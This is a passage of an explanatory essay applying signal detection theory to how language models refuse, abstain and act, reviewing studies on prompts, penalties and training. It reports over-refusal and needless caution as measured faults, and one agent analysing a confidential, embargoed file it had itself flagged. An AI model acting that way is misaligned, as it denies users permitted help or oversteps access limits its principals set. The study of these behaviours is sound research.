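When only 1% of requests are harmful, the best policy under these penalties lets 43% of the harmful ones through, because catching more would mean refusing too many harmless ones. A positive criterion therefore doesn't show that a grader was lenient about harm. Safety benchmarks often contain a much higher share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic, so a model whose criterion suits ordinary traffic could look reckless on one.

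The optimal criterion also moves toward zero as discriminability improves. With half the requests harmful and a penalty ratio of 19, it is −2.94 at a d′ of 1 and −0.98 at a d′ of 3. Two models with identical penalties and beliefs can therefore have very different criteria. Multiplying c by d′ corrects for this, because the product equals ln β if the model's criterion is optimal. For Llama 2, the implied β was 0.26 without Meta's prompt and 0.038 with it. The prompt had the same effect as increasing either the penalty for harmful help or the odds of harm about sevenfold.

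### How system prompts shift the criterion

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied the effect of prompts on a larger scale, testing 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts fell into eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Some prompts only named the priority, while others explained when to apply it or what to do in doubtful cases. The requests stayed the same while the prompts varied. Refusal counted as the "yes" response, so a lower criterion c means more refusals.

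Prompt family affected the criterion much more than discriminability, with a partial η² of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. Partial η² measures how much of the variation a factor explains after excluding what other factors explain. The criterion averaged 0.553 with prompts that favored answering and 0.302 with prompts that favored refusing, and it was lower with the refusal-favoring prompts for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. More detailed prompts also lowered the average criterion, from 0.506 to 0.363, without reliably changing d′.

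The average criterion stayed positive even when the prompt favored refusing. The scoring may partly explain this, because Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't count a clarifying question or an offer of safe help as a refusal. A model that answered a harmful request with a safe alternative scored a miss. Automated judges saw only the response and sorted it into one of six categories. One person who checked 105 responses agreed with 69% of the final labels, and most disagreements involved safe help.

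Differences between models were much larger than differences between prompts, with a partial η² above 0.9 for both measures. The study offers little evidence about its three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gupta and Tanwisuth limited costs by giving them only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the ten open-weight models. When they restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the prompt family still mattered more for the criterion (0.215) than for d′ (0.060). But only eight of those requests were unsafe, so a single changed response to one prompt would move the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points.

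### Reluctance to act and a preference for "No"

Models can also be too cautious when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with FlipAct, 1,880 questions about whether using a tool would be wise in some physical situation. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but makes a dangerously wet one worse. The right answer depends on the room, but the model needs the same knowledge of humidifiers in both cases.

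A formula measures how much the tool would help. If v is the current state, with 0 as normal, and m is the change that the tool makes, the score is

|v| − |v + m|.

A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a room that is two steps too dry and −2 in one that is three steps too wet. The right answer is "Yes" whenever the score is above zero. Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's answers and defined the criterion as the score where the curve crosses 50% "Yes". Since "Yes" is the answer in favor of acting, a positive criterion means reluctance to act.

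The team tested 44 open models, and 21 had a well-determined criterion. Of these, 18 were conservative, meaning they answered "Yes" less often than they should have. The median model approved about half of the helpful actions. In nine of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" answers never reached 50%, so their criteria are extrapolated and show the direction of the bias better than its size.

No model said "Yes" reliably more often when a tool helped by three steps than when it helped by one. If a penalty for rash action were making models cautious, they should have said "Yes" more often as the case for acting grew clearer. But the questions conveyed the size of the problem only through words such as "slightly" and "dangerously", so models may not have treated a higher score as stronger evidence.

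Some of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues checked for this with reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" approves the action. Suppose a model has a criterion of +4 on the original questions and −3 on the reversed ones, where positive values mean reluctance to act in both cases. Its threshold for acting is the average, +0.5, and its preference for "No" is half the difference, 3.5. Four of the 16 models in this check showed roughly this pattern, with a preference of 3 to 4 and a threshold within one step of zero. The other 12 were still conservative after the correction.

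FlipAct doesn't show where the caution came from. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so size alone can't explain it. The caution also doesn't look like a general trait, because across 18 models the FlipAct criterion had almost no correlation (r = −0.01) with the criterion on When2Call, a benchmark that tests models' decisions about when to call a software tool. If training had made some models cautious about acting in general, they should have been cautious on both.

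### Newer agents that act more readily

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) applies signal detection to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It introduces 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and stop on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing tool or a contradictory record. Abstention includes both refusing and asking the user for clarification, so it is broader than admitting ignorance. Abstaining is the "yes" response in this analysis, so a positive criterion (c) means the agent leans toward acting.

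All 17 models leaned toward acting, though Claude Opus 4.7 only slightly. Some failures had little to do with whether the model noticed the problem. In one case, GPT-5.4 acknowledged that a file was confidential and under embargo, then wrote an analysis of it anyway.

Liu and colleagues also compared models within four families. The table shows the latest change for two families and the full range for the other two. The last column gives the β for which each model's criterion would be optimal, calculated from c × d′. A higher value means the model acts as if needless abstention were worse or problems were rarer.

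| Model | d′ | c | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.46 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek's newer model was more willing to act, with its criterion rising by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.41), but it was hardly better at recognizing when it should stop. GPT-5.5 improved in discriminability and also leaned further toward acting. Gemini's criterion fell, but its implied β barely changed, so better discrimination could account for most of the fall. The Gemini and Claude comparisons set a small, cheap model against a larger one, so they don't isolate the effect of model generation.

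Liu and colleagues suggest that rewarding action during training would produce the DeepSeek pattern. This is plausible, because a grader that scores only completed tasks gives no credit for stopping. However, they compared finished models and didn't train one to test the idea.

The criterion can also shift by more than this without any training. One added sentence in the system prompt, allowing the agent to ask a question or decline, lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's criterion from 0.76 to 0.38, while its d′ stayed about the same (1.32 and 1.35). A longer instruction that listed problems to check for raised its d′ to 1.80, so prompts can sometimes improve discriminability too. But it also made Claude Opus 4.7 too cautious. Opus's criterion fell to −0.65, and the share of legitimate tasks it handled correctly dropped from 76% to 56%.

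### What else can move the criterion

A measured criterion reflects costs, assumed base rates and habits of wording together. Llama 2's implied β of 0.26 is therefore compatible with very different penalties. Its penalty ratio would be about 4 if its assumed base rate of harmful requests were 50%, but about 380 if that rate were 1%. The calibrated model A and the underconfident model B were indistinguishable for the same reason, because their choices revealed only the product of two unknowns.

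Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, showed that information about base rates can move the criterion even when no penalty has changed. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. "AI" counted as the "yes" response, so a positive c means a bias toward answering "human". Some prompts said that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and others said 80%. The higher figure shifted the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the stated percentage.

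Raising the base rate from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so an ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models raised them too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. Post-training can therefore change a model's criterion by changing how it uses a base rate, even if the relative penalties for the errors stay the same. The size of the excess is uncertain, because post-trained models generally gave more extreme log-odds and the shift also depended on how the sentence was worded.

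Wording alone shifted the criterion substantially. Reversing the order of the options "human" and "AI" moved it by 0.78 on average, about three times the difference between Gupta and Tanwisuth's answering and refusing prompts. Kim and Kim's experiments with stock refusals, which involved no grader, also suggest that wording affects the criterion. If every response that didn't comply counts as a refusal, removing the stock phrase raised Llama 3.1 8B's criterion from −1.17 to −0.75 or −0.50, depending on the set of harmful prompts. Its d′ also rose, from 1.77 to 2.61 or 2.11.

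A change in the evidence can also shift c. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* points out that in human vision, such a shift can come from the way the senses encode a stimulus. If safety training made every request containing "kill", harmful or not, seem more harmful to a model, the computed criterion would fall even though the model's threshold had not changed.

A low d′ is also ambiguous, because it describes a model's responses, and the model's internal activity may contain distinctions that its responses don't show. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these separated human texts from AI texts well, with a median d′ between 1.35 and 3.70 across three collections of texts. The models' own answers often had a d′ near zero, or below zero where models judged human texts more AI-like than the AI texts. Similarly, a model that refuses harmless and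 harmful requests alike could distinguish them internally without using that distinction in its responses.

The standard formulas assume that the evidence has the same spread for both kinds of case. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this with three small models that answered factual questions, using the probability a model gave its answer as the evidence. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. When the spreads are unequal, moving the threshold changes the computed d′. Suppose the evidence averages 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.67. A threshold of 1 gives a d′ of 2.2, and a threshold of 2 gives 2.6, although the model is no better at telling the requests apart. A small difference in d′ between models with very different criteria is therefore weak evidence that one discriminates better than the other.

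Cacioli also found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, changed both the criterion and the measured ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same sampling settings.

### Tying a shift to the grader

The best way to link a criterion to a grader is to train copies of one model with different penalties, as Liang and colleagues did for abstention. If abstention is the response and the unanswerable questions are the ones that call for it, a positive c means a lean toward answering. Their abstention rates then give these values:

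| Penalty for abstaining on an answerable question | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | −0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.18 |

Introducing the penalty moved the criterion by 0.48 toward answering, with a fairly small change in d′. This is close to the shift of about 0.6 that the theory predicts if the model has an even chance of answering an answerable question correctly, since a penalty of 0.5 then doubles the odds of unanswerability at which the model should abstain. Doubling the penalty to 1 should have moved the criterion by about another 0.3, but it stayed where it was and d′ rose instead, perhaps by chance.

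A similar experiment on refusals could triple the penalty for harmful help and change nothing else. The best criterion would then fall by (ln 3)/d′, which is 1.10 for a model with a d′ of 1 and 0.55 for one with a d′ of 2. Discriminability should stay the same, and the criterion should shift more in the model that is worse at telling requests apart. Training with several penalty ratios, and repeating each run, would show whether the criterion changes with the size of the penalty or only with its presence.

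All the copies should start from the same fine-tuned model. Where Laubrock could follow post-training stage by stage, most of the change in d′ came during supervised fine-tuning. A researcher who compared only a base model with its finished version could therefore attribute to the grader a change that happened before grading began.

The tests should also use the same requests, system prompt and sampling settings for every copy. Researchers could ask each copy what share of requests it expects to be harmful, and use reversed questions to measure any preference for a particular word. If c × d′ falls by about ln 3 while both measurements stay the same, the penalty is the most likely cause.

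## Whether models change their answers when the stakes are stated

If a model weighs its chance of being right against the penalty for an error, changing the penalty should change its decisions. Researchers can test this without retraining by writing the scoring rule into the prompt. A larger penalty can only make abstaining more attractive, so researchers don't need to know the model's confidence.

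Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on 30 questions, a 70% chance on 40 and a 95% chance on 30. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the answer threshold is 50% and the model should abstain on 30 questions. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 90% and it should abstain on 70. A model with inaccurate estimates would abstain on different numbers of questions, but it should never answer a question at the 90% threshold that it declined at 50%, unless the stated penalty changes its estimates.

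### Frontier models under a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues ran this test on SimpleQA with the same four frontier models as in their consistency check. In a note after each question, they told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold t, and said that abstaining would score t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. This is equivalent to scoring 0 for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error, so thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. In another condition, they told the model never to abstain.

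All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table gives their average scores per question, with abstentions scored as 0. The figures for the two larger penalties come from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which quotes them for comparison with smaller models.

| Model | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated | Penalty of 3, stated | Penalty of 9, stated |
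|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the penalty of 1 improved every model's score. The instruction never to abstain also raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of right answers from 37% to 46%. At the larger penalties, however, every model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A model that scores −1.01 with a penalty of 9 must have answered at least 11% of the questions wrong.

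Kalai and colleagues describe the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence, but models with accurate confidence estimates would also lose points if they raised their thresholds for answering, but not far enough.

### Penalties of up to 100 points

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) stated much larger penalties in their prompts. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on school arithmetic, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. They instructed the models to maximize their expected reward. In a control condition, they offered "I don't know" as an option but mentioned no penalty.

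No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions in any condition, a total of about 70,000 answers. Between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong, so with a penalty of 100, the models therefore lost between about 5 and 35 points per question. The models also almost never abstained in arithmetic.

The stated penalty had a clearer effect on the science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them when the prompt stated no penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty was 100. DeepSeek-Chat went from 1.6% to 10.9%. The medical and science questions both listed "I don't know" as a fifth option, so the format can't explain why these models chose it for science but never for medicine. They may have been almost certain of their medical answers. A model that gives each of its answers a more than 99% chance of being correct should answer everything even with a penalty of 100, so the absence of abstentions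 could reflect bad estimates of accuracy rather than insensitivity to the penalty.

Overconfidence doesn't explain every case. With a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that an arithmetic problem was ambiguous and that the safest reply was "I don't know", then gave a wrong number.

Moon summarizes several other studies, which also disagree about how far models respond:

- Wu and colleagues, in the 2025 paper *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found that frontier models abstained more on multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but still departed from the choices that would maximize their scores. They chose better when the prompt posed the decision by itself, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.
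- RiskEval, a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, found that abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. Scores improved when the researchers applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterward.
- I-CALM, a 2026 study by Zong and colleagues, found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward may matter more than its size.
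- Kumaran and colleagues, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, found that large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Confidence predicted abstention, and in one model it had a causal effect on it.

The last study is the best evidence that models can use confidence when deciding whether to answer. But in that study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%, while in Mohamadi and colleagues' medical test, it never abstained when it needed a 99% chance of being right. The questions and prompts differed, but the stated stakes weren't the main influence on how often it abstained.

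### One line of instructions

Moon separated the effect of the stakes from the effect of the wording. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The three checkpoints for each model were one from after supervised fine-tuning, one from after training on preferences, and the released version.

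The models answered short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA under Kalai and colleagues' stated rule. For 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding one line, which told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates:

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
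| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention when it should have increased it. The drop was 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.2) with the line and 5.5 points without it.

Other wording changes also had large effects at the 75% threshold. Expressing the rule as a 3-point loss per error produced 24% abstention, and two paraphrases produced 35% and 10%. A sentence that invited the model to say "I don't know", without mentioning a threshold, produced 55%. Asking for a reply of a few words reduced abstention to 9%.

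Abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to increase. But Moon also tested eight other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four of them abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions when the prompt included the extra line, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

A constant abstention rate would make sense if a model gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being correct. With the extra line, the released OLMo 3 abstained on about 97% of the questions. When it had to answer the ones it had declined, it was right only about a third of the time. Later tests showed that the models could partly distinguish the questions they would get right from those they would get wrong. Without that ability, abstaining on all the declined questions would be reasonable.

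### Decisions that no estimate can justify

A model that declines a question at a 75% threshold but answers it at 90% is inconsistent, whatever chance it gives its answer of being correct. Moon looked for such decisions across five thresholds from 50% to 99%, without the extra line. On average, a checkpoint made decisions on 13.5% of questions that no fixed estimate of that chance could justify. The share ranged from 1.4% for an early OLMo 2 checkpoint to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3.

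The result depends on what counts as abstaining. The main grader, a language model, judged replies by their content and often counted them as abstentions even if they didn't openly decline. When Moon counted only replies that declared an abstention in the first sentence, the inconsistent share was between 32% and 54% for the three OLMo 3 checkpoints but at most 2.3% for the others, so the evidence of inconsistency is strong only for OLMo 3. Even there, some reversals could be noise, or the stated threshold could have changed the model's estimate of its own answer.

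### Supplying the probability

Moon also ran the test in which the model is given its chance of being right. For each of 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its own answer, stated a probability between 20% and 95% that the answer was correct, repeated the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. At 95%, it should answer at both thresholds.

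Moon measured how much the probability of answering fell when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. The responsiveness score is the average fall for stated probabilities between the two thresholds, minus the average fall for those outside them. The score is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

The score can understate a gradual response. A model with thresholds in the right places could score only 0.22 if its probability of answering rose gently around each one. Moon therefore also estimated the stated probability at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain:

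| Model | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, released version | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| SmolLM3, released version | 40% | 55% | 62% |
| Tulu 3, released version | 11% | 7% | 5% |

OLMo 3 adjusted its answers in the right direction, but only about a third as much as it should have. Its choices depended almost entirely on the supplied probability, so errors in its own estimate are unlikely to explain the shortfall. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 are harder to interpret because their choices depended about equally on the supplied probability and their own assessment of the answer.

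When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average responsiveness score rose to 0.18, and Tulu 3's checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models choose better when given the decision by itself.

Some larger models applied the rule better even with the question present. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, scored 0.31, although Moon tested them on only 20 questions. But when they had to decide whether to give their own answers, with no probability supplied, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only 3.4 percentage points for Qwen3 and 2.6 for Phi-4, even with the extra line. Their ability to compare two numbers in a prompt had little effect on their ordinary decisions.

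The 12 checkpoints' decisions to answer or decline were also only weakly related to their stated confidence. Where Moon could make the comparison, the checkpoints answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. At the 75% threshold, the released OLMo 3 declined 65% of the questions despite stating confidence above 75%. However, stated confidence is weak evidence of what a model estimates, because OLMo 3 reported at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers.

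### Applying the threshold outside the model

Like Che and colleagues, Moon had the surrounding system apply the threshold. Each checkpoint answered every question, then judged in a new conversation whether its answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the model's probability of replying "True" into a realistic estimate of the chance that its answer was right.

| Threshold | Answered by the model, with the extra line | Right, of those | Answered by the system | Right, of those |
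|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The external threshold scored clearly higher at 50%, mainly because the system answered many more questions. The models therefore had information about which answers were right but didn't use it to answer more when the penalty for errors was low. At 75%, the difference in scores could be due to chance. At 90%, both methods scored about the same as abstaining on everything, because so few answers were likely enough to be right.

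For these results, Moon set the conversion using known answers from the same collection as the test questions. When Moon set it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 75%, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had abstained on all of them. Judging by the score, only about half of those answers were right, so a given probability of "True" was evidently less reliable on PopQA. When the conversion was set on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious, although at the 50% threshold it still beat the models' own decisions with the extra line.

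### Teaching a model to follow the threshold

Moon next fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The training examples gave an answer when the model's estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold (50% or 90%), and "I don't know" when it didn't.

The trained model followed other thresholds poorly. It answered 31% of the questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but asking for a reply of a few words raised that share to more than 90%, so the learned caution also depended on the wording of the prompt.

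A second version was trained on four thresholds: 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. It answered 64% of the questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and the share of questions with inconsistent decisions dropped from 14.6% to 0.1%. But at 75% it scored no better than it would have by always abstaining, and asking for a short reply still made it answer 93% of the questions. Moon trained this version only once and used 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all the improvement.

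In a third variant, Moon trained OLMo 3 to state its confidence, but in two of three runs the model gave 29% for nearly every answer. At a 75% threshold, however, Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, both when trained to decide whether to answer and when trained to report its confidence. Each of these results comes from one training run. OLMo 3's failures therefore don't show that models can't learn to follow a threshold.

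Mohamadi and colleagues tried the same idea with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3.5 4B on difficult mathematics problems, randomly choosing a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 for errors and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points.

The average of the five penalties is 3.6. If the policy ignores the number in the prompt, its expected reward is the same as if the penalty were always 3.6:

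share right − 3.6 × share wrong.

Training can therefore raise the reward by teaching the model one moderate level of caution, without teaching it to adjust to the stated penalty. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* also describes a version with a stated threshold, and Mohamadi and colleagues note that this version did not adapt to the threshold.

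### One model for each penalty

The penalties had a much larger effect when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model with each one, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The reward followed the same +1, −λ, 0 rule that Che and colleagues studied. These are the results for Qwen3.5 4B on 2,538 mathematics problems:

| Penalty in training (λ) | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those answered |
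|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

As decision theory predicts, a larger penalty led to more abstentions and fewer errors. The models also abstained selectively. On the 154 problems that the model trained with a penalty of 1 usually declined, the model trained without a penalty got only 34% of its attempts right, compared with 88% overall. But on the 878 problems that the model trained with a penalty of 10 usually declined, the unpenalized model got 75% of its attempts right. Abstaining on those is reasonable under a penalty of 10, but the model would seem far too cautious to a user who minds errors less.

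The effect also carried over to a new kind of question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on short medical questions and tested it on the 1,273 exam questions that the 11 prompted models had never declined. It abstained on 24% of them after training with a penalty of 1, 74% with a penalty of 2 and 94% with a penalty of 5. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 53% without a penalty to 86% with a penalty of 5.

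Training the same model with a penalty affected its abstention rate much more than stating the penalty did. Before the penalty training, the model abstained on 6.6% of the short medical questions when the stated penalty was 1 and on 5.9% when it was 5. The models trained with those penalties abstained on 46% and 93%, respectively.

Training with a very large penalty could also make a model abstain too much. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything and so scored 0. Under that same penalty, the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle, so answering some puzzles was worthwhile. The total abstention resembles the collapse that Che and colleagues studied. The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed too, abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles around training step 80, but that rate fell to about 10% by step 300.

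When training didn't collapse, it could do better than an external confidence threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model to report its confidence on the mathematics problems, then withheld answers whose confidence was below the threshold. The two methods performed about equally without a penalty. At a penalty of 10, the model trained with that penalty got 63% of the problems right, compared with 43% for the confidence method, and both gave wrong answers to about 3%.

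### Why insensitivity does not clear the grader

If a grader always penalizes errors heavily, a model can raise its score by abstaining more often on questions that look difficult, without representing the size of the penalty or comparing it with a probability. Because the penalty never changes during training, the model gets no training in responding to a different one. Such a model would abstain too often entirely because of the grader, and it might keep doing so when told in a prompt that errors carry only a small penalty.

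In the medical experiment, the penalty strongly affected the model when applied through training but hardly at all when stated in the prompt. A model's failure to respond to stated stakes is therefore evidence that it doesn't weigh them when it answers, but its caution could still have come from the grader.

A model's failure to change its answers when the stakes are stated does not show that its grader is the cause. At a stated threshold of 75%, the released version of OLMo 3 abstained on 70% of Moon's questions, while those of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 each abstained on about 5%. However, these models differ in many ways besides their graders. OLMo 3's abstention rate rose from 48% after supervised fine-tuning to 70% after preference training. Its confidence in its answers to separate multiple-choice questions also rose, so falling confidence probably does not explain the extra abstentions. But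 Moon compared existing checkpoints and did not vary a penalty in training, so the results do not show whether a penalty caused the increase.

A model that responds to stated stakes may simply be following instructions. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more when told to, but that result doesn't show why they answer or abstain when nobody states a rule.

These results also weaken the test in which a researcher announces a new scoring rule to distinguish the calibrated model A from the underconfident model B. The test works only on models that follow stated thresholds, so the researcher should first check whether a model follows them and, if it doesn't, retrain it with a different penalty.

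The most detailed evidence of insensitivity comes from small models. Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the experiments used short factual questions and varied the threshold in only one basic wording. In three model families, the larger model responded more when Moon supplied the probability. On a revised set of SimpleQA questions, none of the four small released models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, unlike Kalai and colleagues' frontier models. Those frontier models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may follow stated stakes even better. The experiments also tested only abstention, so they don't show whether a model would refuse fewer harmless requests if a prompt stated the penalty for refusing them.

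Mohamadi and colleagues' separately trained models would allow a more direct test of whether a model's lean toward abstaining is fixed. A researcher could tell the model trained with a penalty of 10 that errors no longer carry a penalty. If it still abstained on a third of the mathematics problems, its lean would not depend on the stated stakes, whereas answering nearly all of them would mean it was adjusting to those stakes. Mohamadi and colleagues rescored the same answers under different penalties, which can't show whether a model would answer differently when told the penalty had changed.

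## Corrections to the penalty, the training and the decision

A model can be right to lean toward caution. Some errors do far more damage than others, and a model that weighs them correctly will refuse some harmless requests and abstain on some questions it could have answered.

### When caution is a fault

A model's lean toward one kind of error is wrong when the grader's penalties for the two kinds are out of proportion to the harm each does to the people affected. Suppose a grader penalizes harmful help 19 times as heavily as a needless refusal, but harmful help is only 4 times as bad for the people affected. The grader's penalties favor refusing whenever the chance of harm exceeds 5%, but the people affected would want a refusal only when it exceeds 20%.

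The table applies both ratios to 1,000 requests. The last two columns give the total harm to the people affected, where one unit is the harm from one needless refusal.

| Requests | Chance of harm | Best choice at a ratio of 19 | Best choice at a ratio of 4 | Cost of complying | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | Comply | Comply | 48 | 588 |
| 300 | 10% | Refuse | Comply | 120 | 270 |
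| 100 | 40% | Refuse | Refuse | 160 | 60 |

The two ratios lead to different decisions only for the 300 requests with a 10% chance of harm. Refusing them causes people a loss of 270 units, while complying would cause a loss of 120. But if the true ratio were 19, complying would cause a loss of 570 units, and refusing would be right. About 270 of the 300 requests are harmless in both cases, so a count of refused harmless requests can't show whether a model is too cautious.

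The true ratio is hard to estimate because a needless refusal hurts the user, while harmful help often hurts a stranger. A survey of users alone would probably understate the ratio, since Zheng and colleagues' participants liked full compliance best even when they had a malicious motive. A developer's own estimate may be too high because it includes the scandal that would follow a harmful answer.

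Even the right ratio does little for a model that confuses harmless requests with harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, the true cost ratio is 4, and the model sets the best criterion for the ratio used in training. The total cost to people is then:

| Penalty ratio in training | d′ of 1 | d′ of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 580 | 111 |
| 4 | 334 | 78 |

Correcting the ratio removes about 40% of the damage when d′ is 1. The corrected model still does three times as much damage as one with the wrong ratio but a d′ of 3. Recalibration would not change these figures, because the calculation already assumes accurate probabilities.

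### Training against the worst scores

Developers sometimes make the penalty lopsided on purpose. A common way to combine graders is to add a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score, and a high score on one can then hide a very low score on the other. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a remedy from economics, where an extra loaf of bread matters more to a starving person than to a well-fed one. They replaced the harmlessness score r with

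ln(1 + r) if r is positive, and 2r if r is zero or negative.

Suppose a dangerous answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and a moderate answer scores 1 for each. Adding the scores gives both answers a total of 2. After the transformation, the dangerous answer scores 1 and the moderate one 1.69.

The transformation also discourages gambling. If an answer has an even chance of scoring +1 or −1 for harmlessness, its average score is 0 before the transformation and −0.65 after it. An answer that always scores 0 therefore becomes the better choice. A one-point loss now counts 2.9 times as much as a one-point gain, and a five-point loss counts 5.6 times as much as a five-point gain.

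Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with and without the transformation, and used a language model to compare the two versions' answers. Excluding ties, the version trained with the transformation was rated less harmful in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the 75% figure overstates how much the typical answer changed.

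These results show that extra caution about harm need not make a model less helpful on ordinary requests, but they don't cover harmless requests that look harmful, where over-refusal usually appears. The researchers chose the size of the penalty by searching for the settings with the best average win rate. That is a reasonable way to tune a method, but the resulting penalty doesn't measure how bad the harm is to the people affected.

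### What written policies leave open

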